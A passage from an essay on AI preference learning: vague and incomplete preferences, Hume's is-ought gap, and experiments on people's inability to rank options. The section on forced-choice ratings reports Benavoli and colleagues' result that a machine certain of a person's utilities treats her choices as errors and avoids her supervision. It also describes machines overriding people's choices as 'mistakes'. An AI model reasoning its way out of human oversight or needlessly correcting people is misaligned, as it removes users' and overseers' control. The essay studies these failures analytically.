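where E[U(*m*)] is how good the resulting choice will be on average and C(*m*) is the cost of the thinking involved.

This casts doubt even on the energy tariff example. Suppose another hour of comparing suppliers would save a customer $15 on average. If she would pay $20 to avoid that hour, she is right to stop, even though she ends up with a more expensive supplier. If she would pay only $5, she stopped too soon. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so a machine can identify a mistake only if it has information about how much she dislikes the task, which is one of the preferences it was meant to learn.

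Resource rationality may well make a machine's guesses more accurate, because measurements of how quickly people think and how much they remember would rule out some explanations. But it still relies on a standard, the best use of limited thought. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the approach briefly and think it would be extremely difficult to carry out. They also argue that if we explain biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced, we have to assume that people want roughly what evolution selected for, which they clearly don't. People who use contraception, for example, are not failing to get what they want.

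Starting from a number and adjusting it is a sensible way to estimate a price if the number comes from a price tag, but not if it comes from a social security card. Resource rationality might explain why Ben has this habit, but we still wouldn't know what he should have bid or how much the wine is worth to him.

### Whether this is Hume's problem

Hume argued that conclusions about what ought to be do not follow from premises only about what is. Armstrong and Mindermann compare a person's behaviour to the "is" and her reward function to the "ought".

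Taken literally, that seems wrong, because a reward function describes only what someone wants. The theorem shows that one kind of fact doesn't follow from another. Similarly, a dim star nearby can look exactly like a bright star far away. Astronomers need further measurements or assumptions to tell the two apart, but they don't need a view about how bright a star ought to be. Some of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call normative are also factual. For example, the assumption that hardly anyone hates everything she does is a claim about human beings that is either true or false.

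The comparison with Hume works better for assumptions about what counts as good reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann want an explanation of a person's behaviour that matches human judgements about rationality, but Savage and Allais judged the same choices differently. A machine can report, without taking sides, that Savage accepted the axiom and Allais didn't. But if it has to correct the choices of someone who has never considered the axiom, it can't avoid taking sides by gathering more facts about who accepts it.

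In *Learning values, or defining them?*, Armstrong contrasts two questions. The first is whether a teapot is floating somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars, which has an answer even though nobody knows it for certain. The second is whether Argentina really won its 1986 World Cup match against England. Argentina won officially, but Maradona scored one of the goals with his hand. Someone who asks the second question may already know all the relevant facts, and the answer depends on what she means by winning. Armstrong thinks researchers often present a method as a way of finding a person's true reward function when they are in effect defining that person's values. He would rather they asked whether the definition is a good one.

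Marta's wish for decaffeinated coffee is like the teapot, because the machine can be right or wrong about it. Joe's case is like the football match if his standards really do change between one o'clock, when he wants cake, and six, when he regrets it. The machine could know about both the wish and the regret, and no other fact about him would show which was the mistake.

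## What uncertainty means when a want has no precise answer

In a case like Joe's, the machine in an assistance game would still assign a probability to each answer, even though there may be no correct answer to be uncertain about. How much this matters depends on how often wants lack a precise answer, and why.

### Door handles, floor space and risk

Thoma explores the problem through the flat-hunter whose choice can depend on the pictures in an estate agent's office. We can call her Hanna. She wants a tasteful flat, but "tasteful" is vague. Imagine a long row of flats that differ only in their fixtures. The first is clearly tacky and the last is clearly tasteful, but neighbouring flats differ by no more than an ornate golden door handle. Hanna is indifferent between any two neighbouring flats, because one door handle can't turn a tacky flat into a tasteful one. But she definitely prefers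 the last flat to the first. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give every flat the same number as its neighbour, and then the first and last flats would have the same number too.

Even if each of her desires is precise, Hanna may have no settled way to weigh them against each other. Flat C is small and close to nature, with a medium commute. Flat D is larger and has a short commute, but it is far from nature. Suppose she can't choose between them. Thoma gives a reason to doubt that she is indifferent. Imagine that D's building has flats of every size, and that the largest is clearly better than C. If Hanna were exactly indifferent between C and D, she would choose a flat just one square metre bigger than D over C. But she would probably still be unable to choose.

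Philosophers use small improvements like this to distinguish incomplete preferences from indifference, but the test can mislead if the person doesn't notice the improvement. In one model that Benavoli and colleagues describe, a person has a single utility function but can't tell two options apart unless their values differ by more than some threshold. An extra square metre might then make no difference to her choice. But two improvements that were each big enough to notice would always lead her to choose D. It starts at most one threshold below C, and the two improvements together would raise it to more than one threshold above. If Hanna still can't choose after ten more square metres and a noticeable cut in the rent, her problem is probably not that the flats seem too similar.

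The third source of imprecision is risk. Carla, who makes the Allais choices, can become consistent by playing safe both times or by gambling on the larger prize both times. The strength of her desire for money does not by itself determine which she should do. Thoma points out that the standard axioms allow a person to dislike risk itself, even if every extra dollar matters to her exactly as much as the last. To choose between the two corrections, Carla also needs a settled attitude to risk. Thoma suspects that people who make these choices often have no attitude that would favour one correction over the other.

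### The precision fallacy

Many economists would say Hanna should be more precise. Thoma thinks the best argument for this is practical, because an estate agent who charged for every change of mind could exploit inconsistent preferences, as in Lichtenstein's imaginary trades.

Thoma's "precision fallacy" is the inference that economists can measure Hanna's interests with a precise utility function because it describes preferences of the kind she ought to have. The inference fails because, as with the car buyer's circle, there may be several ways to make her preferences consistent and nothing to favour one of them. Similarly, a school may require every pupil to name one emergency contact, but there is no fact about whom a pupil has named until she fills in the form.

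Hanna could become precise by changing her desires, for example by replacing "tasteful" with an exact standard. Or she could keep her vague desires and pick a consistent ranking to act on. Thoma thinks the second option fits better with the aim of helping people by their own lights, because it doesn't imply that Hanna wants the wrong things. But her interests may remain indeterminate even after she picks a ranking. A machine that learned the ranking perfectly could predict all her choices, but part of what it had learned would be arbitrary.

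The fallacy can also lead to needless interference. If a machine concludes that one flat is really better for Hanna, it may try to correct her whenever she picks the other, although neither choice goes against her interests. Thoma adds that whoever fills in a missing preference is likely to use their own values. For example, advocates of nudging tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier option, and a common method of correcting risky choices treats people as neutral about risk.

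### Evidence that people sometimes can't rank options

Incomplete preferences are hard to detect from ordinary choices, because someone who has to choose will pick something whether or not they have a preference. Some experimenters have therefore compared people who could put off a choice with people who had to make one, and found that the second group chose less consistently. But people may put off choosing for other reasons, such as wanting to keep their options open.

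In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) designed a test that avoids this problem. They showed 218 students pairs of shapes and had them bet on which was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. The students also compared each bet with lotteries that offered the same prize with a known probability. A student could name a single probability at which she would switch from the bet to the lottery, or give a range. If the lottery's probability fell within her range, a coin toss decided whether she got the bet or the lottery.

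A range doesn't prove that a student couldn't rank the two options, because she might have complete preferences and like to hedge. But hedging can't explain every range. Suppose she gives a range of 45 to 55 per cent for a bet on the left shape, and the same range for a bet on the right. She would then accept a coin toss between the left bet and a lottery with a 54 per cent chance of winning, and also a coin toss between the right bet and that lottery. If her preferences are complete, she likes each coin toss at least as much as the lottery.

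Someone who likes to hedge should then also like an even mix of the two coin tosses at least as much as the lottery. This mix gives her the lottery half the time, and a bet on a random side the other half. Her chance of winning is

½ × 0.54 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.52

So she would have to think that a 52 per cent chance of the prize is at least as good as a 54 per cent chance of it. It makes more sense to suppose she accepted the coin tosses because she couldn't tell which option was better.

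In 53 per cent of rounds, the students' answers fitted the standard theory of complete preferences with exact probabilities. They gave at least one range in 41 per cent of rounds. In 43 per cent of those, or about one round in six overall, complete preferences could not explain their answers even if they liked to hedge. Halevy and colleagues found that students who did well on a quiz about the rules gave such answers nearly as often as the rest, so confusion is unlikely to be the main explanation.

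Two of the pairs show the difference between indifference and incompleteness especially well. One was a pair of squares, and the other was a pair of rectangles with almost exactly the same areas as the squares. Students were about as good at picking the larger rectangle as the larger square.

| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the larger shape | 58% | 55% |
| Gave both bets a probability of exactly 50 per cent | 50% | 18% |
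| Gave at least one range | 32% | 54% |

Half of the students answered as an indifferent person would about the squares, where they only had to compare one length. Most gave a range for the rectangles, where they had to consider both length and width, and flats differ in many more ways than rectangles do.

However, the experiment is about imprecise beliefs rather than imprecise wants. Halevy and colleagues used money so that they could assume everyone wanted to win. One shape was larger, and a student with a ruler could have found out which. The results show that someone who can't rank two options isn't necessarily indifferent between them, but not how often this happens when people choose a flat or a career.

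### Two scorings of the same person

Suppose an assistant has to rent one of two flats for Hanna, flat *x* in the city centre or flat *y* by the woods. One way of scoring them gives more weight to her commute, and the other gives more to nature.

| | Scoring 1 | Scoring 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat *x* | 10 | 3 |
| Flat *y* | 4 | 8 |

First, suppose that one of these scorings correctly describes what Hanna wants, and the assistant gives each a probability of 0.5. Flat *x* is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5 on average, and flat *y* is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6. If the assistant can't find out more, it should rent *x*. If it can learn which scoring is correct, it will rent *x* in the first case and *y* in the second, for an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9. Learning the answer is therefore worth 9 − 6.5 = 2.5. A robot has the same kind of reason to wait for a human to decide whether to switch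 it off.

Suppose instead that both scorings fit Hanna's preferences equally well. She wants a short commute and to be near nature, but nothing about her determines how much weight each should have. The assistant could represent this with a set that contains both scorings, without assigning them probabilities. Flat *x* is better on one scoring and flat *y* on the other, so neither flat ranks above the other. The gain of 2.5 also disappears, because there is no correct weighting to find out.

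The assistant may still have good reason to ask Hanna, because she might think it over and decide. But her answer would be a new decision rather than a report of an existing preference. An assistant that works only with probabilities, like the one that booked events, would miss this difference. If she said *x*, it would conclude that *x* had probably been worth 10 to her all along.

The average of 6.5 also depends on how the assistant compares the two scorings. Doubling every number in the second scoring doesn't change the preferences it represents. But the average for *x* becomes (10 + 6) / 2 = 8 and the average for *y* becomes (4 + 16) / 2 = 10, so *y* now has the higher average. Anyone who averages the scorings has to put them on a common scale, even if one of them is the truth about Hanna. An assistant that only checks whether the scorings agree can avoid this problem.

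However, it still needs a rule for choosing when the scorings disagree. Suppose a third flat, *z*, scores 7 on both. Benavoli and colleagues describe one rule that allows any option unless another beats it on every scoring, and a second that allows only options that come top on at least one scoring. The first rule allows *z* and the second excludes it, although *z* looks like a sensible compromise. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes a third rule, from the philosopher Isaac Levi, which allows any option that comes top on at least one weighted average of the scorings. With equal weights, *z* averages 7 and beats both *x* and *y*, so Levi's rule allows it.

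### Degrees of belief when the facts run out

Philosophers who study vagueness disagree about whether it makes sense to assign a probability to something indeterminate. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, gives the example of a patch of colour between red and orange. Many people think there is no fact about whether it is red.

Epistemicists, as Thoma explains, hold instead that vague words have sharp boundaries, but that nobody can know where they are. On this view, one particular door handle makes the difference between a tasteful flat and one that isn't. If we extend the idea to Hanna's preferences, one scoring is correct, and a probability of 0.5 expresses ordinary ignorance. But if the answer is unknowable, the assistant can never gain the 2.5 that learning it would be worth, so it should just rent *x*.

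If both scorings fit equally well with everything Hanna thinks, feels and would choose, it is hard to see what could make one of them correct. An epistemicist could reply that facts about her determine the weights in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. That may be possible, but it gives us no reason to believe that such weights exist.

The philosopher Hartry Field proposed that someone who considers a question indeterminate should reject both answers. Their degrees of belief in the two answers need not add up to one, so they might have no confidence that the patch is red and no confidence that it isn't. This fits the idea that neither scoring is the single truth about Hanna, but it makes decisions difficult. If the assistant has a degree of belief of 0 in each scoring and multiplies each score by that degree of belief, both flats are worth 0. A damp basement that scores 1 on both scorings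 is also worth 0, although it is clearly worse than either flat.

The assistant could instead count only each flat's lowest score, which is 3 for *x*, 4 for *y* and 1 for the basement. This would rule out the basement, but it would also favour *y* over *x*, and nothing about Hanna supports such a pessimistic rule.

Williams argues that a rational person has to resolve the indeterminacy capriciously, by choosing at random, but that this choice then limits her later ones. The limit can protect her from a loss. Suppose Hanna lives in *x* and swaps it for *y*, since neither is better. For the same reason, she then swaps *y* for a flat that scores 9 and 2, which is just like *x* but with a broken lift. Each swap seems acceptable, but she ends up with a flat worse than *x* on both scorings. If choosing *y* commits her to the second scoring, she will refuse the flat with the broken lift, because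 it scores only 2 while *y* scores 8.

However, it isn't obvious why a random choice should bind Hanna. If she finds the city more appealing next spring, having once picked the woods at random seems a weak reason to stay there. The proposal is harder to accept when a machine makes the choice. Hanna might reasonably object if an assistant tossed a coin to decide what mattered more to her and then followed the result for years.

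In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams argues that choices between conflicting values are choices under indeterminacy. If so, the problem of the two scorings has the same structure as the problem of the colour patch. If the assistant ought to rent the flat that Hanna wants, and it is indeterminate which flat she wants, then it is also indeterminate what the assistant ought to do. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams distinguishes this from the more familiar case where there is something one ought to do but one doesn't know what it is.

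### When a person has to choose anyway

Companies that collect ratings for RLHF usually make people pick one of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this forced choice can make a rational person look irrational to a machine.

In their model, a person who has to choose between options she can't compare weighs her scorings differently each time, as Iris might with honesty and kindness. The weight on the first scoring, *w*, varies around an average, *t*. Hanna chooses *x* when *w* is above 5/11, or about 0.45. If *t* is 0.5 and *w* has a standard deviation of 0.1, she chooses *x* about 68 per cent of the time.

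Lemma 4 gives the general formula. If *x* scores higher than *y* by Δ₁ on the first scoring and by Δ₂ on the second, then

P(*x*) ≈ Φ( (*t*Δ₁ + (1 − *t*)Δ₂) / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) )

Here τ is the standard deviation of *w*, and Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For Hanna, Δ₁ is 6 and Δ₂ is −5, so the formula gives Φ(0.5 / 1.1), which is again about 68 per cent. If a machine models her as having a single utility function, she will appear to make random errors. These apparent errors are greatest where the scorings disagree most.

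This can give the machine a reason not to consult her. Suppose it is certain that *x* is worth 6.5 to her and *y* is worth 6. It expects 6.5 if it chooses *x* itself, but only 0.68 × 6.5 + 0.32 × 6 = 6.34 if it lets her choose, because it treats every choice of *y* as a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a machine that is certain of her utilities will always avoid her supervision. A machine that is uncertain about them may still benefit from asking.

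The proposed remedy is to let people say they can't compare two options, and to have the machine keep the scores separate instead of averaging them. Proposition 5 shows that leaving the decision to a rational person is then never dominated, meaning neither acting at once nor doing nothing is clearly better. This removes the machine's reason to avoid her, but it is weaker than the result for a person with a single utility function, where an uncertain machine always does best to let a rational person decide.

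For example, suppose Hanna lives in *y* and the machine proposes *x*. In the model, she stays where she is, because *x* isn't better. Consulting her leads to scores of 4 and 8, while moving her without asking leads to 10 and 3. Neither result dominates the other, so the theorem gives the machine no reason either to ask her or to avoid asking. Benavoli and colleagues assume that an undecided machine takes no action, which is a sensible safeguard but an additional rule.

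They also show that a machine can use ordinary probabilities to learn about incomplete preferences. In one simulation, a person has two utility functions and may keep both options when neither is better on both functions. The machine starts with a probability distribution over pairs of utility functions and updates it by Bayes' rule. After 100 choices, it recovers two functions that would lead to the same choices. Probabilities can therefore represent the machine's uncertainty about Hanna's preferences, even when those preferences are imprecise and must be represented by a set of utility functions.

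This partly answers Spizzirri's objection that an assistance game has to assume with certainty that a person has a utility function. But the machine in the simulation assumes from the start that she has exactly two, and that she accurately reports when she can't compare options. A real person might say "I can't compare them" because she is tired or doesn't want to disappoint anyone.

### Rankings with gaps

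The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a way to derive an incomplete ranking from a person's past choices. As Thoma describes it, their method ranks one option above another only if the person consistently prefers it across contexts. If her choices vary and there is no clearly identifiable mistake, such as a false belief, the method leaves the options unranked. For example, if Hanna takes the larger of two otherwise identical flats in every context, the larger flat ranks higher. If she picks *x* after an annoying commute and *y* after looking at pictures of a forest, the two remain unranked.

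Thoma considers this one way to avoid the precision fallacy. It would justify fewer interventions than preference purification, though she notes that it can still support definite recommendations, such as on pension plan defaults. The alternative is to keep a precise measure and admit that it no longer reflects only what people want. In that case, she thinks the values should be chosen openly and under democratic control.

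Bernheim and Rangel's method can make the opposite mistake to purification. Hanna might definitely prefer *x* but sometimes choose *y* by accident. If nobody can identify the accident, the method leaves *x* and *y* unranked even though she prefers *x*. An assistant that never acted without a clear ranking might also do very little, like a machine under the cautious rule that Carroll and colleagues considered.

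### Learning facts and refining values

So far, Hanna has had to choose between *x* and *y* as they stand, but she could also think more carefully about what she wants from a flat. London and Mohseni call this refining one's values, and distinguish it from learning facts about the world. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. At first, each thinks that whatever one gains the other loses. After reflecting, the arborist realises that he mainly wants the seeds, and the baker realises that she mainly wants the rind. They can then divide the orange in a way that suits them both, without having to learn anything new about the fruit.

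London and Mohseni prove that, under certain conditions, refining one's values has a positive expected benefit. Suppose Hanna values "a flat near the woods" at 6. She expects that more thought would let her distinguish two equally common kinds of flat, one worth 8 to her and the other worth 4, but she can't yet tell which is which. She would get 6 on average by choosing now, but if she reflects first, she can pick the kind worth 8. The proof assumes that reflection is free, that she is uncertain about its result, and that her current valuation equals the average of what she expects to think afterwards. If reflection takes time or effort and brings smaller and smaller gains, she should stop when the next gain would no longer be worth it.

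Refinement can sometimes resolve a conflict between values without anyone weighing them. Suppose Hanna thinks about why she wants to live near nature and realises that she mainly wants somewhere green to walk before work. She now distinguishes central flats beside a canal, which could give her that walk, from the rest.

| | Share of central flats | Scoring 1 | Scoring 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the canal | One third | 12 | 9 |
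| Elsewhere in the centre | Two thirds | 9 | 0 |

Central flats still average 10 and 3, as *x* did. But a flat beside the canal beats *y* on both scorings, so Hanna can choose it without deciding how much extra commuting she would accept to be near nature. Levi, by contrast, treated inquiring into one's values as a search for their relative weights.

The theorem guarantees only some chance of resolving a conflict in this way, and only if the possible results of reflection include an option that, like the canal, is best on both scorings. There may be no such option. London and Mohseni's basic model also gives a person a complete ranking of everything she could consider, though she has worked out only part of it so far. That seems to assume the hidden precision that Thoma doubts. They reply that their results also apply to people whose values have no common measure, and their theorem about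 conflicts does keep the two values separate.

An assistant could help Hanna refine her values by pointing out distinctions she hadn't considered, as a good estate agent might. Its suggestions could also shape what she wants, as questions did in the experiments on constructed preferences. But if it finds her a flat beside the canal, it can serve both of the desires she started with, even if there was never a fact about whether she preferred *x* to *y*.
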